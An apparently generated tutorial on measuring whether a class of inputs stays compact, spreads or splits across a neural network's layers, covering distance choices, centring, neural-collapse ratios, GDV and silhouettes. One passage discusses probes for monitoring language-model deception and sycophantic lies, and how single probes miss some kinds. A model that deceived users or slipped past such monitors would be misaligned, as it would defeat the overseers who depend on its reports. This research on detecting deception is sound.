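# Measuring whether a class stays together across the layers of a neural network

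## What it means for a class to stay together inside a network

Neural networks work with categories that people have already named, such as dogs, handbags, nouns and lies. Interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, often starts from one of these categories and looks for its counterpart among the numbers inside the network. There may be one counterpart or several. A network that labels every photograph of a dog correctly may represent the photographs as one tight group, a loose scatter or several separate groups, and the arrangement can change from layer to layer.

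### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of its pixels. The first layer turns this list into a new list, the next layer works on the result, and the last one produces the output, for example a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Each layer consists of many small computing units, and the number a unit produces for an input is its activation. The input's representation at a layer is the list of all that layer's activations, in a fixed order.

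Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, write the network as f = l ∘ g, where g maps the input x to the representation h = g(x) at the chosen layer and l maps h to the output. The later layers receive only h, so a difference between two photographs that does not change h cannot affect the output.

A list of numbers also gives a position. Two numbers give a point on a map, three give a point in a room, and distance is calculated the same way with two thousand. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) represented each photograph by its activations just before the final classification step of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. That layer gives 2048 numbers, so each photograph becomes one point in a space of 2048 dimensions. Another layer gives another list, often of a different length, and therefore another point. Language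 models produce a separate list for every word or piece of a word, so Ponde and colleagues averaged these lists to get one point per sentence.

The outputs of each layer form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, made such tables at sixteen depths of a ResNet-50. Each row keeps its label from table to table while its numbers change, so it is possible to track whether a class stays together through the network.

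### Compact, spread or split

Suppose a network processes a hundred photographs of dogs, half taken indoors and half outdoors, and represents each as a point at one layer. The class is compact if the points lie close together compared with their distance from the points for other things. It is spread if the points lie far apart but without a gap, so that other dogs always lie between two distant ones. It is split if the indoor dogs form one group and the outdoor dogs another, with few points in between. In each case the network may answer "dog" for all hundred photographs, so the output alone does not reveal the arrangement.

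Spread and split are easy to confuse because both put members of the class far apart. In a layer with a single unit, each photograph is a point on a line. Four dogs at 0, 3, 6 and 9 are evenly spread, while four dogs at 0, 1, 7 and 8 form two pairs. The average distance between two dogs is 5 in both cases. An average distance can therefore show that the members of a class have moved farther apart, but a separate measure is needed to show whether the class has split.

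Compact classes are common where a network has learned the category. In ResNet-50 and in a smaller classifier, Ponde and colleagues found that photographs of cats, dogs and cars lay closer to their own class than to the other two, and that cats and dogs lay closer to each other than either did to cars. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar result for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. When ten words were each placed in the same fifty sentence templates, prompts that contained the same word formed concentrated local clusters. Fifty templates vary much less than fifty photographs, so a class that is compact in this test may be looser in ordinary use.

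Categories that a network never learned tend to hold together less well. Ponde and colleagues also tested microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns. People recognise both at a glance, but neither was among the labels in the classifiers' training data. Inside the networks, images of each kind differed from their class average far more than the cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. Distance from the average alone cannot distinguish a spread-out class from a split one, because rangoli images might form several tight groups and still lie far from their common average.

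The clearest example of a class splitting comes from images of clothing. Hoyt and Owen used a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, including bags, and plotted each layer's points in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated groups. One group contained purses, whose handles stand well above the body, and the other contained clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose straps lie almost against the bag. The groups had connected by about layer 91 and appeared to have merged by layer 163 or 173. The network labelled 983 of 1000 test bags correctly. Training rewarded only the right label, so nothing in it favoured keeping the two groups apart. Flat and high-heeled sandals separated along a single well-chosen axis in the middle layers, although the t-SNE plots did not show two clear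 groups, and trousers showed no such division.

Networks do not always erase divisions within a class in their later layers. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) measured grouping within classes across the layers of 64 networks trained on coarse labels that each cover several finer categories, and found that the grouping increased with depth on average.

How compact a class is depends on training as well as depth. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into two classes and compared the points before and after training. Each class became more compact, and the centres of the two classes moved further apart. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the centres still moved apart but the classes hardly shrank. In such a network, the points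 in a class apparently draw together only if its members share something the network can detect, in addition to their label.

### Class, cluster and concept

A class is a set of inputs that people have given the same label. A cluster is a set of points that an algorithm has grouped by some rule. A concept, in the strict sense needed here, is a distinction that the network both encodes and uses in later computation. Research papers often shift from one of these to another, which causes much of the difficulty in reading them.

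A class may not form a cluster inside a network. Ponde and colleagues compared a hundred hateful tweets with a hundred harmless ones in two language models. The typical distance between tweets from different classes was only 1.012 times the typical distance between tweets from the same class, where 1 means no separation. For sentences about computer science and about Shakespeare, the ratio was about 1.4 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Human annotators also disagree about what counts as hate speech, so the models may reflect a label that has no clear boundary.

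A cluster need not correspond to a gap in the data, because many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests. If the user requests two, such an algorithm will split the evenly spaced dogs at 0, 3, 6 and 9 into a left pair and a right pair, and the output will look much like the output for the dogs that really were in two pairs.

Researchers readily interpret clusters as concepts. *Cluster Paths* (2025) records which cluster an image belongs to at each of several layers and identifies concepts from the places where these paths diverge. In photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, one path contained formal portraits of men in suits, while another contained both men and women in warmer tints and softer light. These descriptions of the groups are useful, but they don't establish whether the network relies on suits or lighting when it predicts hair colour.

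Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, hold as a principle that a network need not use the information a researcher can recover from its representations. They draw on both neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers can read the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Similarly, language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also urge care about what the mere presence of information can show. Information can also be usable without being used. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several disciplines, discusses information in a "usable format",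 such as one that a simple linear calculation can extract, on the assumption that the next layer could do the same, though it may not.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found directions in a large language model's representation space that separated true from false statements in every domain they tried, from definitions to ethics. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The general distinction could be read from the activations, but the experiment gave no sign that the model used it to answer questions.

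Distances and clustering algorithms can show that indoor and outdoor dogs lie apart at a given layer. Claiming that the network has two concepts of dog requires a further argument, which normally includes an experiment that changes the representation and measures the effect on the output.

### Why one probe, prototype or direction may not be enough

Much work in interpretability looks for one object per category, such as a probe (a simple classifier that reads the category from the activations), a prototype (a typical or average member), or a concept direction (a direction along which points move when one property changes). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the linear representation hypothesis, which much of this work assumes. Under this hypothesis, each concept Cᵢ has one vector cᵢ, and the representation of an input is the sum of the vectors for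 the concepts it contains, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If the network represents a category in several unrelated ways, that category has no single cᵢ.

A single prototype, made by averaging a class's examples, may not represent the whole class. If the dogs are at 0, 1, 7 and 8, their average is 4, where there is no dog. Ponde and colleagues found that an average pattern built from sleeping cats fitted standing cats about equally well, but one built from Indian roads fitted Turkish roads noticeably worse. The choice of layer also matters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) suggests looking for the prototypical bird in the last layer where all birds still belong to one cluster, before they separate into breeds.

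The evidence on directions is broader. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 image models and asked, for example, whether the step from two to three is the same for handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres. They paired similar images of two and three, subtracted one representation from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. They found a common direction within one kind of image in 99.1% of tests, but when applied to another kind of image, that direction beat a random baseline in only 52.2%. This transfer rate depended heavily on the property. It was 99.3% for the step from dog to horse across photographs and other styles of picture, but 18.3% for the step from dry to wet.

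Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. Their fragmentation score counts the pairs of image types between which a direction fails to carry over. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the points of a class have separated into groups. A class can split into groups and still have a shared concept direction. For example, photographs and sketches of dogs may lie in different regions while the step from dog to horse has the same direction in both. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses "fragmentation" in another sense, for the scatter of directions that a language model produces across questions about one subject.

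Crabbé and van der Schaar show how a direction can fail even when the network does its job perfectly. Take a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. It needs to separate the four animals, but nothing in its training obliges it to put the striped ones on one side of a straight boundary and the plain ones on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore let a concept occupy a region that may include several clusters. (They mean by "concept" any property that a user specifies through examples, which is looser than the sense given above.)

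Whether a class stays together matters for monitoring AI systems, because developers would like one probe to detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a language model. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A generic probe averaged 0.689, the best single probe they could select reached 0.721, and probes matched to the type of deception averaged 0.797. The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. Better performance from several probes also does not prove that deception forms separate groups of points with gaps between them, since a single loose class could produce the same result.

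A probe trained on one part of a class can fail on another even when the two parts share a direction. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. A common direction therefore existed that the probes trained on narrower data had missed, and their low score did not show that the model holds the two kinds of falsehood separately.

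The first step is to choose examples, layers and a distance. The second is to measure how far apart the members of the class lie at each layer, and the third is to check whether they have formed groups. If they have, one follows the groups from layer to layer, checks that they are not a product of chance or of the algorithm, and looks for the property that divides them. Comparison with published results then shows whether the pattern is unusual for that kind of network. It makes sense to ask whether the groups are distinct concepts only after these steps.

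## Choosing the examples, the layers and the distance

The same class can look compact or scattered in the same network, depending on the examples, the vectors taken from the network and the distance measure. It is best to make these choices before looking at any results, because later choices can easily favour the pattern one hoped to find.

### The class, its comparison and its known subgroups

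The distance between two dog images means little without another distance to compare it with, so the test needs a comparison class. Cats, which were closer to dogs in the tests by Ponde and colleagues, are a strict comparison, and cars are a lenient one. Using both shows how much a result depends on the choice of comparison class. Apart from the label, the images in the two classes should be as similar as possible. If the dog photos are snapshots and the car photos come from sales catalogues, the distance between the classes partly measures photographic style.

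A comparison set can also contain traces of the class. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for units in language models that respond to one concept by contrasting sentences about it with sentences about other concepts. When they doubled the contrasting set from 1000 sentences to 2000, the selection of the most specialised units became less stable. One explanation they offer is that a larger set is more likely to include related material. For example, a sentence about cats in the contrasting set for "dog" may also mention dogs.

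For variety, a language model wrote half the sentences for each concept as stories and half as factual descriptions. This builds two subgroups into every class. If the cat sentences later form two groups, the split may reflect this difference in format rather than anything about cats. Researchers should therefore record such properties for every input at the start: breed, setting and image style for photographs; format, length and style for texts; frequency and position in the sentence for single words. A spreadsheet with one row per input is enough.

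### One vector per input

At most layers a network produces many vectors per input, and one has to reduce them to one.

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each filter yields a grid of activations. *Attention, Please!* describes replacing each grid with its mean as the standard treatment. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this method and called it global average pooling. Near the end of a ResNet-50, it reduces 2048 grids of 7 × 7 activations to 2048 numbers.

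Averaging discards position, so a dog on the left of the picture and the same dog on the right get nearly the same vector. Concatenating all 100,352 activations instead may place the two pictures far apart.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and keep one vector, called a token, for each patch. Many add a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) gives the class token as the usual summary in these models, but the average of the patch tokens is also common. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) points out that averaging ignores shifts of the image by construction, whereas a class token has to learn this in training. The class token is also harder to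 compare across layers because it enters the network as the same vector for every image. All distances therefore start at zero, and in early layers they partly reflect how much information the token has collected so far. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins the class token and the patch average into one longer vector. For SigLIP 2, which has no class token, it substitutes the output of the model's pooling layer. The patch average is the easier choice for a depth profile, the curve of a measure across the layers, because every vision transformer has one at every layer.

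In language models that read from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The dog bit the postman", the vector for "dog" contains nothing about the bite. The last token's vector can draw on the whole text, so it is a natural choice for a class of sentences, although the model also uses it to predict the next word. For a class of words, the vector can come from the word's own token, either in a fixed prompt or averaged over many sentences.

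In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared these options for 5000 nouns in eight language models. They calculated how similar the nouns were at each layer and correlated the result with similarities derived from the models' answers in two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model picked the two words most related to a given noun from 16 candidates. In the free-association task, it named five related words of its own. The correlations below are averages over models and layers.

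| Context of the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 ordinary sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for the forced-choice task | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for the free-association task | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The task instructions resemble the test, which may explain part of their advantage but not all of it, because agreement with FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also rose from 0.15 with averaging to 0.21 with the other three contexts. The choice of context had an even larger effect on the depth at which agreement with the forced choices peaked, which was about 30% of the way through the network with the three prompts and about 72% with averaging. Two researchers who extracted the vectors differently could therefore place the same structure in different parts of one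 model.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes a word's senses and topics. This may be acceptable when testing whether nouns stay together, but an average can't show whether uses of "bank" split into rivers and money, because it merges the two senses before any measurement begins. Agreement with the forced choices also rose with word frequency, from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most common third, so a difference between rare and common words may reflect their frequency.

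The simplest approach is to use every layer and take the vectors at the same point in each, for instance after each transformer block (attention followed by a small network). Schiekiera and colleagues did this but left out the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every context. Keeping that layer is useful for measuring how much of a grouping was already present in the input.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

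The Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is the straight-line distance, √(Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²). Cosine distance compares only their directions. It equals 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where u · v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones.

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can give a point different nearest neighbours. If a layer with two units represents three photographs as A = (2, 1), B = (6, 3) and C = (1, 2), the Euclidean distance is 4.47 from A to B and 1.41 from A to C, so C is closer to A. But B is three times A and points in the same direction, so the cosine distance is 0 from A to B and 0.2 from A to C, which makes B closer.

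Euclidean and cosine distance no longer disagree if every vector is first scaled to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so both rank all pairs in the same order, a relation that *Chaos in reason* (2026) also notes. The choice between them therefore depends on whether length matters. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) treats every distance as a hypothesis about the space, with Euclidean distance assuming that length carries meaning and all axes count equally, and cosine distance assuming that only direction counts. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), the size of the movement between hidden states helped to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was correct. Cosine versions of the score did much worse, though they were competitive on some other models.

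Both distances can change even when the network computes the same function. For example, doubling a single unit's activation and halving the next layer's weights on that unit changes both distances but leaves the output the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that the coordinates of a representation are not unique. A grouping that appears under only one distance is therefore somewhat suspect.

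### Why raw vectors mislead in transformers

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. If random words have a similarity of 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than two arbitrary words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the similarity of random pairs, layer by layer.

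Much of the effect comes from a vector that all representations share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averaged the representations of each of the 1000 most frequent tokens, then took the mean of these averages. The typical distance of a token's average from this overall mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in GPT-2's early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If the deviations from the mean have equal length and are at right angles to the mean and to one another, the cosine similarity of two token averages is 1/(1 + r²), where r is this ratio. That gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3, close to the pattern in Ethayarajh's measurements.

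Over GPT-2's last two layers, the typical distance from the mean grew from 68 to 115 while the length of the mean grew from 99 to 379. The points moved apart, yet their directions became more alike. A raw Euclidean profile would show tokens spreading out at the end of the network and a raw cosine profile would show them drawing together. (Ratios that remove scale, which belong to the next step, help with the Euclidean version.)

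The average similarity between vectors from different prompts varies widely across models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token vectors and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A raw similarity of 0.8 within a class would therefore be far above average in the Llama and Mistral models but ordinary in the Pythia model.

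A single unit can also dominate the distance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021, *All Bark and No Bite*) split cosine similarity into the contribution of each unit. In two layers of XLNet, an early language model, one unit out of 768 supplied about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. They then deleted the largest contributors and compared the new similarities with the original ones. After they deleted one unit from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the originals. After they deleted three from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23%. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The dominant units tracked a token's position and punctuation, so a raw distance could make a class of nouns appear to split only because half of them start a sentence.

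Newer models have such units too. Adler and colleagues counted units whose typical size exceeded 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer, and found 10 of 3072 in Llama-3.2-3B and 53 of 5120 in Qwen-3-14B. The influence of these units on distances varies. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after subtracting the mean, the largest unit held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

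Extreme values also gather at particular tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations as values, usually fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged over all tokens of a text and found that almost any two words had a cosine similarity near 1.000, because one early token dominated the average. Leaving out the first token fixed the problem. Cárdenas Piepereit noticed this while debugging, but it is easy to check on one's own model. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the massive activations emerged at one particular layer and then stayed nearly constant, so if an average includes the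 affected token, every class could appear to contract suddenly at that layer.

### Centring and scaling

Centring means subtracting a layer's mean vector from every representation at that layer. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, because every point shifts by the same amount, but it can change which points are closer by cosine distance. The mean of A, B and C in the example above is (3, 2), and subtracting it gives (−1, −1), (3, 1) and (−2, 0). The cosine distance is now 1.89 from A to B and 0.29 from A to C, so C has become closer to A than B is.

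Centring can have just as large an effect on real models. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a layer's average representation from one sampling time to the next. Centring lowered the cosine similarity from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the similarities inside one model from its answers, from other models and from standard word vectors. Their predictions explained 59% of the variance with centring and 50% without.

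Centring does not always help, however. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation across all groups together from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group checked, for example from 0.455 to 0.375, and the paper kept the raw vectors. Whether a class stays together also depends on differences within a type, so an improvement across the whole dataset is a weak reason to prefer centred vectors.

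Per-unit scaling divides each centred activation by that unit's standard deviation, its typical variation across inputs. A unit that ranges over hundreds then counts as much as one that ranges over tenths. With this step, Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity and no longer appeared to deteriorate in later layers. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) reports that its measure of similarity between models gave surprisingly low scores without such scaling, especially for Llama models. But scaling also enlarges units that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise, and it shrinks a large unit even if that unit separates the class.

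For transformers, cosine distance on centred and scaled vectors is a sensible default, with raw Euclidean distance reported beside it. If the two give different results, measuring again without the few largest units shows whether those units cause the difference.

### How many examples, and which ones

To test the effect of sample size, Fedzechkina and colleagues drew between 100 and 500 sentences per concept, repeated each draw eight times and measured how much the selected units overlapped. The overlap was around 0.8, improved little beyond 300 sentences and was almost the same at 400 as at 500. Distances may need more or fewer examples, but researchers can choose the number the same way, by drawing several samples of each size and increasing the size until the results no longer change much. The number of pairs is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough, because many pairs share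 an input. Four hundred inputs give 79,800 pairs, but one odd photograph affects 399 of them.

Detecting a split takes more examples than estimating an average distance, because even the smallest subgroup needs enough examples to stand out as a group. If 5% of the dogs are photographed in snow, a hundred dog photographs will include about five in snow, too few to tell a separate group from a few outliers.

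Centring on the overall mean distorts cosine distances when the classes differ in size. Suppose the centres of the dogs and the cars lie 10 units apart, and each member lies 3 units from its own centre, in a direction perpendicular to the line between the centres and to every other member's deviation. With equal numbers, the overall mean is halfway between the centres, and the cosine distance between two members of the same class is 0.26 for both classes. With 900 dogs and 100 cars, the mean is 1 unit from the dogs' centre and 9 from the cars'. The cosine distance becomes 0.9 between dogs and 0.1 between cars, although both classes are exactly as spread out as before. Drawing equal numbers avoids this, as does centring on the midpoint of the two class averages.

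The examples should also be held out, meaning not used to train the network. Late in training, the last-layer representations of a training class tend to shrink towards a single point, which is known as neural collapse, but those of new photographs of the same kind may not. Measuring training and held-out examples separately shows how much of a class's compactness extends to new inputs. We often can't know which texts a language model was trained on. Newly written sentences are safer, but sentences from a single generator may be unusually uniform. In tests by Fedzechkina and colleagues, the ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.34 for GPT-4 and 0.18 for a smaller Mistral model.

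Any quantity estimated from the data needs the same care. Schiekiera and colleagues calculated the mean for centring from 80% of their words and applied it unchanged to the other 20%, on which they tested their predictions. Researchers can likewise choose the layer, distance or scaling using one part of the examples and make the measurement on another.

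## Measuring how far apart the members of a class lie

### Mean distance and variance

The simplest measure of spread at one layer is the average distance over all pairs of members. A class A with n members, whose representations are h₁, …, hₙ, has n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Its mean intra-class distance is

d(A) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, summed over all pairs with i < j.

The mean inter-class distance between A and a class B with m members averages over all nm pairs that take one member a from A and one member b from B:

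d(A, B) = 1/(nm) · Σ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖.

Both formulas also work with cosine distance, but the algebra that follows needs Euclidean distance.

Squared distances are closely tied to the variance. Let μ be the mean of the class and eᵢ = hᵢ − μ the deviation of member i from it. The total variance is V = (1/n) Σ ‖eᵢ‖², which equals the sum of the variances of the single units. For any two members,

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = ‖eᵢ‖² + ‖eⱼ‖² − 2 eᵢ · eⱼ.

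Now add this up over all n² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The products eᵢ · eⱼ cancel, because the deviations sum to zero, and the squared lengths add up to 2n Σ ‖eᵢ‖² = 2n²V. A member is at distance 0 from itself, so the whole sum comes from the n(n − 1) pairs of different members. Their mean squared distance is therefore 2n²V / (n(n − 1)), or

mean squared distance = 2n/(n − 1) · V.

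With 400 members the factor is 2.005, so there is no need to compute every distance. The formula also means that the mean squared distance contains no information about the class beyond its variance.

For two classes A and B, the same algebra gives a mean squared distance between members of A and members of B of V_A + V_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖². When a class spreads out, its mean squared distance to every other class therefore grows, even if no centre moves.

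### Why raw distances cannot be compared across layers

If a layer multiplies every activation by ten, every distance also grows tenfold, but the class is no looser than before. Distances also grow with the number of units. If each unit varies equally, going from 256 units to 1024 doubles the typical distance.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, show that raw distances can misleadingly suggest that a class is spreading apart. They trained four networks, each with four layers of 1024 units, two on images and two on data about academic publications. At every layer they plotted a histogram of the Euclidean distances between pairs of members of the same class. The distances grew almost exponentially with depth, but the peak of the histogram gradually moved left within its range. Jia and colleagues concluded that members of a class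 tend to get closer in relative terms.

The position of a peak is a rough standard of comparison, since a few very distant pairs can stretch the range and push the peak to the left. It also leaves out the other classes. Jia and colleagues examined these separately and found that, in the first layer of one image network, classes with larger intra-class distances also lay farther from the other classes. They left the reason to future work, but the formula for two classes explains at least part of the pattern, because the spread of a class is a term in all its inter-class distances.

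One way to remove the effect of scale is to divide the spread of a class by the spread of the whole data set at the same layer. *Intraclass clustering* does this for each unit, dividing its standard deviation within one class by its standard deviation over all inputs. A value near 1 means that the unit varies as much among pictures of dogs as among all the pictures. More common measures compare the spread within a class with the separation between classes.

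### The variability ratio

Research on neural collapse usually compares two covariance matrices. A covariance matrix has a row and a column for every unit. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries show how far two units vary together. For C classes of equal size, with class means μ_c and overall mean μ_G, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, define

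Σ_W = average over all inputs of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ,

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ.

Σ_W describes how members vary around the mean of their own class, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. Their sum is the covariance matrix of the whole data set. Papyan and colleagues studied the layer just before the final classification step, but *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) computes the same matrices at every hidden layer.

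The variability ratio, in the form that Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, gives, is

(1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse. Σ_B normally has no ordinary inverse, since C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions, far fewer than the number of units. The pseudo-inverse divides by the between-class variance in those directions and ignores all others.

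Suppose a layer has two units and two classes, dogs and cars, with centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). In both classes the members have variance 1 on the first unit and 9 on the second, and the units vary independently. The between-class variance is 4 on the first unit and 0 on the second, so the ratio is ½ × 1/4 = 0.125. The variance of 9 does not affect it. The ratio would be the same whether the dogs formed two widely separated groups at −3 and 3 on the second unit or did not vary on that unit. A study that compares only dogs with cars can therefore miss a split between indoor and outdoor dogs if the split runs at right angles to the line between the two centres. With more comparison classes, the ratio covers more directions.

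The ratio is lower when classes are narrower in the directions that separate them. It is 0 when members of the same class don't vary in those directions, and it has no upper limit. Directions in which the class means barely differ can dominate it, since dividing by a between-class variance of 0.01 multiplies the within-class variance by 100.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, prefer the simpler Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), mainly because it is easier to analyse mathematically. The ratio counts variation in every direction, so in the example it gives (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. It is 0 only if every class has shrunk to a point.

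The value for dogs alone uses the covariance matrix of the dogs around their own mean in place of Σ_W and keeps Σ_B. When all classes are the same size, the average of these values over the classes equals the ordinary ratio.

For layers with thousands of units there is a cheaper measure, the class-distance normalized variance, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends as a way around the cost of the full ratio. For two classes it is

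(V_A + V_B) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖²).

This measure also runs from 0 upwards, and it needs no matrices. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) computes it at each layer and averages over all pairs of classes. For class A alone, the value is V_A/‖μ_A − μ_B‖² averaged over the other classes B. Choosing between this and the covariance version may matter little in practice, since *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) repeated experiments with a covariance-based normalisation and reached the same findings.

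### The Generalized Discrimination Value

Schilling, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks*, subtract distances instead of dividing them. Their Generalized Discrimination Value, or GDV, first appeared in a preprint, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), *How deep is deep enough?*, which sets out the calculation. First apply per-unit scaling, as described above, and halve the result. Then compute the mean intra-class distance of every class and the mean inter-class distance of every pair of classes. With D units,

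GDV = (1/√D) · [average of d(A) over all classes − average of d(A, B) over all pairs of classes].

The value falls as classes become more compact or move apart. Two clouds of points in the plane, with centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1), had a GDV of −0.72 when the variance on each axis was 0.04, and −0.14 when it was 1. Because of the first step, shifting the data or rescaling any single unit does not change the value.

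Schilling and colleagues give the range as 0 for randomly shuffled labels to −1 for perfect separation, and they present the measure as comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. But only two classes can reach −1. After the scaling, each unit has variance ¼. If C classes of equal size have each shrunk to a point, the formula for the mean squared distance between these points gives C/(2(C − 1)) per unit. The GDV can therefore go no lower than −√(C/(2(C − 1))), which is −1 for two classes, −0.745 for ten and about −0.71 for a thousand. For handwritten digits, Schilling and colleagues measured about −0.4 at the point where the steep part of the curve ended, which is more than half of the possible range for ten classes.

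The GDV counts variation on every unit, including units unrelated to the classes. If a layer has a single unit, and each of two classes has its own fixed value on it, the GDV is −1. Adding 99 units of pure noise raises the GDV to about −0.007, although the first unit still separates the classes perfectly. The variability ratio would stay close to 0, its best value. A GDV near zero is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost a category.

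Mixing the units also changes the GDV. Schilling and colleagues took 10,000 artificial data sets, whose GDV averaged −0.115, and multiplied the points by random matrices. The GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, though the average change was only 0.008. The next layer could undo most such mixing with suitable weights, so small differences in GDV between two layers do not mean much.

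The value for one class is its intra-class distance minus its average distance to the other classes, all divided by √D. The average of these values over the classes is exactly the GDV.

### Silhouettes, class centres and neighbours

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, designed a score for judging the output of clustering algorithms, and it works equally well with labelled classes in place of clusters. For each member i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own class. Compute its average distance to each of the other classes as well, and let b(i) be the smallest of these. The silhouette is

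s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

A member's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. The score is near 1 when the member is much closer to its own class than to any other, near 0 when it is about equally close to its own class and the nearest other class, and negative when it is closer on average to another class. If a class has only one member, that member gets 0 by convention.

Rousseeuw's example used students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from one another. A clustering algorithm put India in a group with four communist countries, where its silhouette was −0.04, so it lay marginally closer to the other group. With a class of photographs, having a silhouette for every member lets one look at the pictures that score lowest. The value for a class is simply the average of its members' silhouettes.

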